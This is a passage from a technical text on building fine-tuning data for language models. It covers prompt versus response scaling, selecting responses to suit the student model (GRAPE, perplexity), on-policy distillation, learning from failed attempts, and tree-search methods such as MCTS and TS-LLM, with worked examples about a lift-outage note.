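They rescaled both logarithms to have a standard deviation of 1 and found a = 4.831 and b = 2.635. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of prompts was associated with a gain of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for responses per prompt. These are not gains per doubling, and the fit has only seven data points. The first four data sets all had one response per prompt, and prompts and responses then increased together, so their effects are hard to separate. The last step is easier to interpret because the number of prompts stayed about the same while the number of responses per prompt nearly doubled. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3 to 49.3.

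A simple model suggests why new prompts are usually worth more when they cost the same. Treat training as estimating an average from n prompts with K responses each. Let σ_b² be the variance between prompts and σ_w² the variance between responses to the same prompt. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)$$

For a fixed total of nK responses, this is lowest at K = 1. If each new prompt costs c_p and each response costs c_r, the best number of responses becomes

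$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_p\,\sigma_w^2}{c_r\,\sigma_b^2}}$$

If responses to the same prompt vary as much as the prompts do, and a prompt costs 16 times as much as a response, four responses per prompt are justified. The *OpenThoughts* results fit this model only if responses to the same prompt vary much more than the prompts do.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to its error bound, adding prompts is much better than adding responses per prompt when every response takes the same compute. When processing a new prompt takes a lot of compute, the best number of responses per prompt grows as the two-thirds power of the ratio of compute per prompt to compute per response. If that ratio increases eightfold, the best number of responses quadruples.

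One or two responses per prompt is a sensible start for a project that can easily write or collect new prompts. Extra responses are more useful when prompts are scarce.

### Filtering answers from a strong generator

Guha and colleagues also tested whether to filter the answers. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those left. For mathematics questions, choosing answers at random gave an average of 41.6 over the eight tests, compared with 40.0 for keeping only answers that a GPT model judged correct, 41.1 for keeping the shortest, and 41.9 for training on all 63,200. Some filters did slightly better on code and science, but not by enough to justify halving the data.

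This seems to conflict with the *daVinci-Agency* experiment, where training on unfiltered data made a programming agent much worse. But that agent trained on its own attempts, while this student learned from a much stronger model. A DeepSeek-R1 response with a wrong final answer can still contain many useful steps that the student couldn't have written. The GPT check may also have removed answers to the harder questions, though the paper doesn't test this.

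*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images and text, likewise found that filtering its 583,000 generated examples by length or difficulty worsened the results. The developers attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers, but the smaller data set is another possible cause.

### Responses that suit the student

GRAPE, a method by Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, picks the response that the student finds most natural. It has three steps:

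1. Collect several good responses to each prompt, from existing data sets or from several generators.
2. Compute the probability P_θ(y | x) that the untrained student gives each response. This takes one pass through the model per response, with no text to generate.
3. Keep the most probable response and run ordinary SFT.

The argument for choosing responses to which the student assigns a high likelihood is that a small fine-tuning set can distort the broad abilities a base model learned from a huge body of text. A response close to what the student would write anyway requires smaller changes to the model. Sharpening also uses a likelihood as the score, but here the student scores responses written by other models.

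In the first experiment, six models answered about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic prompts, and Zhang and colleagues removed wrong answers before selecting responses. GRAPE's selections gave all four student models their best average scores. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 when trained on them, compared with 38.8 when trained on responses from the largest generator, a 405-billion-parameter Llama, and 31.7 when trained on three times as many randomly chosen responses.

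The largest gains were for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 56.7 with GRAPE, compared with 42.9 with the largest generator's responses and 45.1 with the original data set. The comparison with the original data set is doubtful, because that baseline's two scores on TheoremQA exactly match those of a much weaker student and may be a copying error. Without that test, the gap between GRAPE and the original data shrinks from 11.6 to 7.4 points.

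The second experiment covered general instructions and included random selection as a control. It used 350,400 prompts from the training data of two open projects, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, with about 1.03 million responses. Each cell gives the average over the paper's tests, followed by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Student | Least probable response | Random response | All responses | GRAPE |
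|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8, 10.1% | 32.8, 12.8% | 34.2, 12.9% | 35.9, 14.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5, 7.0% | 28.1, 10.6% | 29.9, 10.5% | 31.9, 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6, 8.0% | 46.1, 16.1% | 44.8, 16.0% | 48.6, 20.0% |

(The paper labels the first column of results "Highest", but its description matches only the least probable responses.)

GRAPE beat a random pick by 2 to 4 points on both measures, with the same number of examples. It also beat training on all the responses, which took about three times the compute. Part of the gain may come from the source of the chosen responses. For Llama, training only on the responses from the original SFT data gave 30.5, below the random pick, so any rule that tended to avoid those responses would have seemed effective.

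A test with a single generator rules out that explanation. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained Mistral-7B on the one to which it assigned the highest probability. Its length-controlled win rate was 28.1%, compared with 25.8% when it was trained on an existing data set of responses from the same generator. The win rate without length control rose much more, from 24.3% to 33.1%, which suggests that the trained model's answers also became longer.

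Fit can't be the only goal, because the best-fitting responses are the student's own. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models, sampled solutions from them, and trained fresh copies of the base models on those solutions. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 when trained this way, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original data. They attribute the drop to less varied solutions. A useful response therefore contains something new in a form close to the student's own writing, and GRAPE works only if every candidate is already good.

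### The dispute over perplexity

A common measure of fit is perplexity, which averages over the response's N tokens and so corrects for length:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the student is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) argues that perplexity can be misleading. Wordy, repetitive text has low perplexity because each token is easy to predict from the ones before it, even if the student would rarely write that way.

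They define familiarity instead as the average similarity between a candidate and the responses the student would write. This is the MBR score again, with the student's samples as references. Because it is expensive to compute, they approximate it with self-aligned perplexity:

1. The student answers a small set of prompts, usually 50.
2. For each candidate response, the prompt includes the student's answer to a different question, with an instruction to follow its style.
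3. The perplexity of the candidate after this longer prompt is its score, and lower is better.

In one example, a direct answer had a perplexity of 6.3 under Mistral-7B and a redundant one had 4.5. With a direct answer as the style example, the direct answer had the lower perplexity, at 6.0 compared with 6.7.

Ren and colleagues used the score to choose a whole method of generating data, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, rather than single responses. They tested it with three students of 7 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning, reading and coding tasks, with up to 1,000 training examples each. Choosing the method with the lowest self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.19%, compared with 62.97% averaged over all methods and about 63.5% for always using the best single method.

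These gains are small, but the choice of method matters much more on some tasks. On API-Bank, a test of using software tools, the Qwen student scored 45.7% when trained on one method's data and 33.9% when trained on another's. On school mathematics problems, the methods differed by less than two points. On tasks where more training data helped, the score's rank correlation with the students' results was about 0.42, so the score is better suited to discarding poor methods than to ranking good ones.

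Their results also count against mixing sources just for variety. On API-Bank, the Llama student scored 54.7% with 1,000 examples from the best method. It scored 49.0% both with 1,000 examples from a mixture of the three best methods and with 6,000 from all six. On two other tasks, the mixtures did about as well as the best method or slightly better.

The two methods serve different purposes. GRAPE works when a prompt already has several good responses. With self-aligned perplexity, a trial on 50 prompts is enough to compare ways of generating data, without generating a full data set with each one.

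### Letting the student write and the generator grade

SFT on another model's response has a drawback that selection can't fully remove. During training, the student predicts each token after text that the generator wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by reversing the roles:

1. The student writes a response.
2. The generator reads it and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
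3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the generator's at each of those positions.

A common loss at each position is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over possible next tokens v:

$$\sum_v P_\theta(v)\log\frac{P_\theta(v)}{P_G(v)}$$

Suppose the student has written "Dear neighbours" and gives a probability of 0.6 to a comma coming next and 0.4 to a line break, while the generator gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.75 nats, and training lowers the comma's probability at the point where the student tends to go wrong. A pass/fail check would reject the whole note without showing which token caused the failure.

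Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use on-policy distillation. They also show that the update for each token is proportional to the student's own probability of writing it, so a single step can strengthen options the student already considers but can hardly add new ones. Ordinary SFT on a stronger model's responses is better at introducing new options.

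To find out when the generator's signal helps, they sampled huge numbers of continuations from two small Qwen3 students, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They used these samples to estimate how each possible next token changes the chance of a correct final answer. They then compared the direction of the distillation update with the direction that would raise that chance fastest. A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

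The signal was more useful on failing attempts. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the larger student's average score was 0.058 on wrong attempts and 0.001 on right ones. All the averages were close to zero, and the scores varied enormously between tokens. Many disagreements between the models are about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4", and following the generator on those doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct.

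The best source of the signal depended on the student. For the smaller student, it was a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution, which scored two to three times as high as larger Qwen3 models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student on BoolQ, an 8-billion-parameter model scored highest, though the margins of error overlap. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a student benefits only from guidance close enough to its own way of reasoning, which is similar to the argument for GRAPE. They trained no students, so the scores measure only the direction of the signal, not how much a model would improve.

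They also cite two other 2026 studies. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the method needs a generator that reasons similarly to the student and has knowledge the student lacks. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* traced some failures to students that stopped expressing uncertainty.

On-policy distillation requires the generator to run throughout training and to provide its token probabilities, which rules out services that return only text. It also produces no fixed data set to inspect. These studies concern reasoning, so it is uncertain how useful the method is for constraints like those in the lift note.

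### The tilt towards easy prompts

Keeping only successful responses favours easy prompts, and some selection rules favour them much more than others. Suppose a project has equal numbers of prompts with pass rates of 90%, 30%, 5% and 0%. The table shows each group's share of the training data under three rules.

| Pass rate | Share of prompts | Keep all that pass, N = 8 | Keep one that passes, N = 8 | Keep one that passes, N = 64 |
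|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 72% | 44% | 34% |
| 30% | 25% | 24% | 41% | 34% |
| 5% | 25% | 4% | 15% | 32% |
| 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Keeping every response that passes gives the easiest group 18 times as many examples as the 5% group. Keeping one response per prompt reduces the ratio to about 3, and drawing more samples for prompts with no passing response nearly removes the imbalance. A limit of two to four responses per prompt is a reasonable compromise when variety matters.

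Developers can also correct the mix of prompts directly. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* randomly removed some prompts with short responses, because longer responses usually indicate harder questions. In *OpenThoughts*, choosing questions that a language model rated as difficult, or that got long responses, raised average scores by about 4 to 6 points over choosing at random, far more than any filter on the answers did.

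### Learning from failed attempts

SFT, like DPO, can make use of failures if it skips the parts that went wrong. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tried this with programming agents, whose attempts consist of many steps. A judging model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled each step of a failed attempt as good, unnecessary or harmful. The training loss then gives each step t a weight w_t:

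$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t w_t\sum_i\log P_\theta(a_{t,i}\mid \text{everything before it})$$

Here a_{t,i} is the i-th token of the agent's action at step t. Harmful steps have a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. A harmful step stays in the student's context, so the student can learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

The student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model, and a stronger model generated the attempts. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems the student solved, averaged over seven test runs.

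| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% |
| The same, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Compared with training on everything, dropping the failures added 2.4 points and masking their harmful steps added 3.7. Masking therefore beat dropping by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but this advantage is uncertain because repeating training with a different random seed changed the result by 1.1 points on average. In a separate comparison on failures alone, with several training runs, masking raised the result from 28.5% to 29.7%.

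The masked data set also had twice as many attempts as the one with successes only. The full collection of about 25,000 attempts contained nearly 10,000 successes, enough for a comparison at about equal size, but the paper doesn't report one. The result is still useful for a project that has no more successes to add, and labelling 5,000 attempts cost $660.

Even without masking, training on failed attempts raised the student from 7.0% to 27.7%, a surprisingly large gain. The judge marked only 7% of the steps in these attempts as harmful, but on 444 hand-labelled steps it caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Those errors may explain why masking steps in successful attempts made the results worse.

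### Prompts that sampling never solves

Masking requires a partly useful attempt. Another approach is to start from a known answer and write the reasoning that leads to it. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. The main task was Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The model failed in all 32 attempts on 17% of new problems.

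Korman used the first model's correct attempts to train a second copy, the inverse model, to write the reasoning when given both the problem and its answer. Because the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, Korman added a loss term that makes reasoning from correct attempts more probable than reasoning from wrong ones. Korman kept each new piece of reasoning only if the first model, given the problem and the reasoning, produced the right answer with greedy decoding. The inverse model produced usable reasoning for 30% of the problems that the first model had never solved.

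The table gives results on hard problems, which the first model had solved in at most a quarter of its attempts.

| Further training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 64% |
| SFT on all its own correct attempts | 13% | 75% |
| SFT, 75% of examples from the inverse model | 19% | 87% |
| More reinforcement learning | 23% | 79% |

Across all problems, SFT on the model's own correct attempts gave the highest one-attempt accuracy, raising it from 58% to 61%. So selecting successes improved the model on problems it could mostly solve already, while the inverse model's reasoning helped it solve a wider range of problems.

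The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training only on the inverse model's reasoning raised accuracy on hard problems from 7% to 15%, compared with 13% from training on the model's own correct attempts, but it lowered accuracy across all problems from 82% to 76%. Korman points out that a Countdown answer is a complete formula, which reveals much of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number.

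A lift note has no single correct answer to work back from. The closest equivalent is to show the generator its failed note and the rule it broke, then ask for a revision, as *daVinci-Agency* did with code. If the revision passes, it can be paired with the original prompt in the training data, so the student learns to write the corrected note on its first attempt.

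## Tree search: how it builds a response to train on

Tree search tries to catch mistakes while the generator is still writing, rather than revising a failed lift note afterwards. It divides the response into steps, generates several versions of each step and continues from the promising ones. Best-of-N selection scores only finished responses, so if the generator puts a comma in the first bullet point, it still writes the other two before the checker rejects the note.

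*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes using tree search with language models both to improve a system's answers directly and to generate data for fine-tuning. The second use now extends to instruction tuning. Unlike best-of-N, generating data with tree search requires deciding what counts as a step and which parts of the finished tree to train on.

### Tokens, sentences or drafts as nodes

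The prompt is the root of the tree. Each node below it is a partial response, and a node's children are possible continuations. The width w is the largest number of children a node can have, and the depth d is the largest number of steps. A full tree contains w^d complete responses, far too many to generate, so a search explores only a small part of it.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, present a system called TS-LLM, which they tested with two kinds of node:

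| Task | Node | Width | Depth | Responses in a full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Sentence | 6 | 8 | 1.7 million |
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | Sentence | 20 | 4 | 160,000 |
| Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | Sentence | 6 | 15 | 470 billion |
| Alignment (general requests) | Token | 50 | 64 | about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

With token nodes, the 50 most likely tokens usually include every reasonable continuation. But the tree is very deep, and many of its choices, such as between "the" and "a", hardly matter. Sentence nodes give a much shallower tree with more meaningful choices, but the generator can sample only a few of the countless possible sentences, and the search can choose only from those.

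The best width therefore depends on the task. In the Game of 24, where a wrong first step can make the target unreachable, increasing the width from 6 to 20 and then 50 raised one search method's accuracy from 41.6% to 63.3% and then 74.5%. On GSM8K, increasing the width from 6 to 10 left accuracy at about 52% and generated nearly 50% more tokens.

A node can also be a whole draft, with revisions of that draft as its children. Cheng and colleagues use this kind of tree in *SPAR*. The depth of a node is the number of revisions that led to it. An ordinary scorer can grade every node because each one is a complete response, but adding a node requires generating a full response.

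### Why checking each step can save so much

Suppose a response needs ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. A full sample is correct with probability (1/2)¹⁰, so one success takes 1,024 samples on average, or 10,240 steps. With a perfect step checker, the generator can retry each step until it is right. That takes two attempts per step on average, or 20 in total.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) analyse this advantage more generally in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. They show that the computation needed to sample whole responses can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the computation needed to sample step by step grows roughly in proportion to it.

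The lift note's ban on commas suits a step checker. No later text can undo a comma, so a program can reject a step as soon as it contains one. The other requirements are harder to check early. A note with one bullet point may still end up with three, and a note that hasn't mentioned the stairs may do so in its next line.

For these, the search needs a value function, which estimates how good the finished response will be. If R is the final score and y₁ to y_h are the steps written so far, the true value is

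$$V(x,y_{1:h})=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\mid x,\,y_{1:h}\big]$$

A node's value is the average final score of the responses the generator produces when it continues from that node. If a check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and 60 of 100 continuations of "The lift is out of order" pass, the value is about 0.6. Generating 100 continuations for every node would take too much computation, so developers usually train a network to predict the value.

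### What goes wrong when the estimates are wrong

Suppose the step checker accepts every good step but also 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 attempts at a step, it accepts all 50 good ones and 5 of the 50 bad ones, so 91% of the accepted steps are good. The chance that all ten steps are good is

$$\left(\frac{50}{55}\right)^{10}\approx 0.39$$

With 20 steps, the share of correct responses falls to 15%. A reliable check on the finished response mostly solves this problem. Each response takes about 18 step attempts and 39% of responses pass, so a correct one takes about 47 attempts on average, still far fewer than 10,240. An imperfect step checker is therefore most useful when combined with a reliable final check.

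Small errors in a value function can also distort the data even when every response obeys the rules. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues that resembles the ban on commas, a generator writes *a*, *b* or *c* at random, and the response must not contain *c*. The value function is correct except that it overrates anything ending in *a* by a small fraction ε. A step-by-step sampler that uses these values still avoids *c* but writes *a* too often. Over H letters, the gap between the intended distribution and the actual one grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it reaches a constant size. SFT on these responses would teach the student the same preference for *a*.

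In another example, the value function reflects the effect of each step one step late, so it gives every candidate for the current step the same score and can't guide the choice. It can still show that the previous step was a mistake, which is useful to an algorithm that can go back. Their method, VGB, moves through the tree by randomly adding a step or deleting the last one, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values. They prove that for a broad class of errors in the value function, this stops the damage from growing with the length of the response.

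A value function trained on the generator's own responses can be much better than a general model's opinion. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as the generator and tried three ways to score its steps:

| Source of the values | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B with a prompt | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Trained value function | 52.5% | 64.8% |

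The same generator scored 41.4% and 12.7% with greedy decoding, so searching with the weakest scorer was worse than not searching. Current models are much better judges than GPT-3.5, and prompting one as the scorer may now be enough for some tasks, but comparing search with greedy decoding is still a useful first test of any value function.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search extends all its candidates together, one step at a time. It works like beam search, but keeps the partial responses with the highest values instead of the most probable ones. For the lift note, it might compare six first bullet points, keep two, write six continuations of each, and again keep two.

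Depth-first search follows the most promising branch to the end of the response, then returns to the nearest alternative. It usually skips branches with low values. It produces a complete response early, and later ones share most of their steps with the first, which saves computation but reduces variety. Feng and colleagues used breadth-first and depth-first search to produce ten answers each per GSM8K problem, with a reward model weighting the vote among them. Both methods scored about 56%, but breadth-first search generated about 3,100 tokens per problem and depth-first search about 1,200.

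If either method returns only one answer, it takes the highest-valued child at every step, which makes it very sensitive to the value function's mistakes. On the alignment task, where greedy decoding had an average reward of 0.39, choosing tokens this way gave −1.30, and one of the resulting answers contained the phrase "healthcare policy policy advocacy consulting".

### Monte Carlo tree search

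Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can change its mind about a branch. It makes many short visits to the tree, and the result of each visit updates the estimates for all the steps that led there. The version in TS-LLM follows AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Each visit has four parts:

1. **Select.** Start at the root and keep moving to the child with the highest selection score until reaching a node that has no children yet.
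2. **Expand.** Have the generator propose up to w continuations, which become the node's children.
3. **Evaluate.** Estimate the node's value with the value function. If the response is complete, use its final score instead.
4. **Back up.** Add this value to the running total of every step on the path, and add one to each step's visit count.

Older versions of tree search evaluate a node by continuing to the end, often with random moves, and using the result. With a language model, this means finishing the whole response on every visit, which is slower than using a trained value function but doesn't require one.

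The selection score for continuation a of partial response s is

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

N(s, a) is the number of visits to that continuation, Q(s, a) is the average of the values backed up through it, and π(a | s) is the probability the generator gives it. The sum counts the visits to all the continuations of s. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours continuations it has rarely tried. The first term favours continuations with a high average value. The second favours those to which the generator gives a high probability, and it shrinks as they receive more visits.

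Suppose the generator has proposed three first bullet points for the lift note, and the search has visited only the greeting, which got a value of 0.2. With c = 2, the next two rounds go as follows:

| First bullet point | π | Visits and Q at the start | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Visits and Q after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear neighbours please note | 0.5 | 1, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1, 0.20 |
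| The lift is out of order | 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 2, 0.75 |
| Use the stairs | 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0, 0 |

In round 1, the greeting scores 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.70 and "The lift is out of order" scores 0 + 2 × 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.80, so the search selects the latter. The generator proposes two continuations, "Please use the stairs" (probability 0.6) and "We are sorry for the trouble" (0.4). The value function scores the selected node 0.6. The search backs this value up, so the node's Q becomes 0.6 and its visit count becomes 1.

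In round 2, "The lift is out of order" again has the highest score, 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 × √2/2 = 1.17, so the search moves down to its children. Neither has been visited, so both score zero, and the search breaks the tie by taking the more probable one, "Please use the stairs". The value function gives this line 0.9. Backing up that value gives the line a Q of 0.9 and raises the average for "The lift is out of order" to (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75.

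If the second value had been 0.1, that average would have fallen to 0.35. In round 3, the greeting would then have scored 1.07 and "The lift is out of order" 0.81, so the search would have gone back to the greeting. Plain breadth-first search doesn't make this correction, because it never returns to a branch it has dropped.

After a set number of visits, the search adds the most-visited continuation to the response and starts again from there. Feng and colleagues used 5 visits per sentence on mathematics and 10 per token on the alignment task, where MCTS reached an average reward of 2.22. The same value function had given −1.30 without MCTS. One likely reason for the improvement is that the selection score includes the generator's probabilities, which steer the search away from odd tokens that the value function overrates.

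### TS-LLM: training on what the search finds

A model that searches usually writes better responses than the same model without search. Training on those responses may therefore teach the model to write them directly. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed this idea for the board game Hex under the name expert iteration. The search is the expert, and a neural network learns from it and then guides the next search. TS-LLM applies the same loop to language:

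1. Search with the current model and value function to produce responses to the training prompts.
2. Train the model by SFT on the successful responses.
3. Retrain the value function and the final reward model on all the responses, including the failures.
4. Repeat with the new model and value function.

The value function must be trained before the first search. For GSM8K, Feng and colleagues sampled up to 51 answers per training problem, labelled correct ones 1 and wrong ones −1, and trained a network to predict the label from each partial answer. They then ran the loop once on two tasks.

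For GSM8K, the search produced 12 answers per problem. Removing duplicates left 78,700 answers, 73% of them correct. A new copy of Llama-2-7B was trained on the correct answers together with the original training data. The comparison models were trained on correct answers from 50 or 100 ordinary samples per problem.

The alignment task used GPT-2-small, which has only 125 million parameters, and responses of up to 64 tokens. A reward model scored the responses, and the student trained on the best five of the ten responses that tree search produced for each prompt. A comparison student trained on the best five ordinary samples.

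| Model and way of answering | GSM8K accuracy | Alignment reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, greedy | 41.4% | 0.39 |
| Starting model, MCTS | 51.9% | 2.22 |
| After SFT on sampled responses, greedy | 47.0% (50 samples), 47.5% (100 samples) | 1.16 |
| After SFT on searched responses, greedy | 47.9% | 1.87 |
| After reinforcement learning (PPO), greedy | – | 2.53 |
| After SFT on searched responses, MCTS with the old value function | 54.1% | 2.53 |
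| The same, MCTS with the retrained value function | 56.5% | 2.67 |

On GSM8K, searched data was not measurably better than sampled data. Its lead of 0.4 to 0.9 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points on a test of 1,300 problems. This fits another result from the same paper, in which taking several samples and weighting their votes by reward model score gave 52.3%, about the same as MCTS for a similar number of generated tokens. If search doesn't find better answers with the same computation, there is little reason to expect it to produce better training data.

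The alignment result is more favourable. SFT on searched responses raised the reward by 1.48, nearly twice the 0.77 gained from sampled responses. The student also recovered about 80% of what the starting model gained from searching, compared with about 60% on GSM8K. PPO scored higher, but it updated the model repeatedly, while TS-LLM had only one round.

It is unclear how much of that lead comes from the search itself, because the paper's appendix gives the number of ordinary samples per prompt as 10 in one place and 50 in another. On the test prompts, ten searches of one tree took about 1,600 passes through a model, compared with 2,900 for 50 samples and 600 for 10. Search therefore did better with fewer passes if the comparison used 50 samples, but if it used 10, some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

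These counts appear to cover only the generator, but evaluation can take far longer than generation. In one timing with token nodes, proposing a node's children took 0.067 seconds and estimating their values took 2.02 seconds. A network that shared most of its computation between the two tasks cut the estimation time to 0.074 seconds.

The same reward model trained the value function, chose the training data and graded the final answers. The alignment figures therefore show that the student learned to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. No person or independent judge checked whether the answers were better. The small model and short responses are further reasons not to expect the same gain from a current system.

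Retraining the value function helped on both tasks. Training it from its initial weights on a mixture of old and new data worked better than continuing to train it on the new data alone. Tree search with the trained student scored 56.5% on GSM8K with the first approach and 55.2% with the second.

### Reading the training target off the tree

A finished tree contains many partial and complete responses, and there are several ways to turn it into training data.

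One option is to keep the **best leaf**, the highest-scoring complete response, and run SFT on it, as with best-of-N. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) do this in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* for planning problems such as finding a short delivery route, where many routes are allowed but some are much shorter. During the search, a program removes illegal steps and merges steps that describe the same action in different words, so the search doesn't explore both. They then train the model on every step of the best route. A single high score can be due to luck, so this option depends on an accurate final scorer.

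**The most-visited path.** At each step, this takes the continuation with the most visits. A branch collects many visits only if its estimates stay high over repeated evaluations, so one mistaken value has less influence. Training can also use the share of visits that each option received. Anthony and colleagues compared the two losses in Hex:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen}}=-\log P_\theta(a^*\mid s),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{shares}}=-\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}\,\log P_\theta(a\mid s)$$

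Here a* is the most-visited move. If two moves received 52% and 48% of the visits, the first loss treats the 48% move as wrong, while the second loss treats the two moves as nearly equal. The two resulting networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them. A language model can use the shares in the same way if each node is a token. If each node is a sentence, the closest equivalent is to train on several continuations, each weighted by its share.

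A sibling pair is two continuations of the same node, one with a high value and one with a low value, used as a preference pair for DPO. In the lift note, "Please use the stairs" and "We are sorry for the trouble" could form such a pair after "The lift is out of order". Both responses start with the same tokens, whose probabilities cancel out in the DPO loss, so training acts only on what comes after the branch. Two independent samples usually differ throughout, so it is harder to isolate the decision that mattered.

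Branches that didn't lead to the final answer can also be useful training data. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) trains a model to guide a robot's planning. Later searches succeeded 52.8% of the time when the model was trained on every feasible step in the tree, and 32.3% when it was trained only on steps from successful plans. The unsuccessful plans still contained steps that made good progress. But this model only proposes options for another search, so it may benefit more from variety than a model that has to answer in one attempt would.

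Kim et al. (2026), in *TSLM*, go further and write out the whole tree as one sequence, including the failed branches, so that the model learns to search by itself. Their model solved every Game of 24 problem, while a model trained on ordinary sequences solved 17%. This suits puzzles in which exploration is part of the answer. A reader who wants a lift note doesn't want the rejected drafts, so a model trained this way would have to keep them separate from its reply.

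### Paths the student would not reach

Tree search can find responses that the generator would almost never write in one attempt, and such unlikely responses are harder to learn from. Best-of-N selection makes a response at most N times as likely as it is in a single attempt, whereas a search that samples w continuations at each of d steps and keeps the best one can make a response up to w^d times as likely.

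For the same amount of generation, tree search can produce data much further from what the student already does than best-of-N selection can, as measured by KL divergence. Six samples of an eight-step response take 48 steps, and the earlier formula bounds the divergence for the best one at log 6 − 5/6 = 0.96 nats. Choosing the best of six at each of the eight steps also takes 48 steps, but the bound applies at each step, so the total bound is 8 × 0.96 = 7.7 nats.

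This worsens the mismatch between the text a student learns to continue and the text it writes itself. A student that follows the searched path with probability 0.9 at each step would stay on it for all ten steps only 35% of the time. If the student opens the lift note with a greeting that the search always avoided, the training data contain no example of how to use the two remaining bullet points after such an opening.

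One remedy is to start searches from positions the student reaches on its own. Anthony and colleagues first trained their Hex network on 100,000 positions from games played by a search. They then added three batches of 100,000 positions from the network's own games and used the search to choose the best move in each. The network gained 120 Elo and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, though some of the gain must come from four times as much data. For the lift note, the student would write the first bullet point and the search would look for the best way to finish. If that bullet point is poor, it can be left out of the loss, as in Slinko and colleagues' method for failed attempts.

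Another remedy is on-policy distillation. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) compared a form of it with SFT on the same searched data. The researchers first trained game-playing programs on four simple board games, including Connect4. For each position, a program ran 50 MCTS visits and chose a move. They turned each search result into a short written explanation, which compared the chosen move with its most-visited alternative if the search found a clear difference. Before using an explanation, they replayed the moves it described to check that those moves were legal.

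The SFT student learned to reproduce these explanations. For on-policy training, the student wrote its own response without seeing the explanation. A frozen copy of the same model saw the explanation and supplied the target probabilities for each token. A control used the same on-policy method with data from a simple rule-based player that didn't search. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics tests and on board games it hadn't trained on.

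| Training | Mathematics, average | Games won | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% | 65% |
| SFT on search explanations | 30.3 | 20% | 35% |
| On-policy, rule-based player | 33.9 | 35% | 70% |
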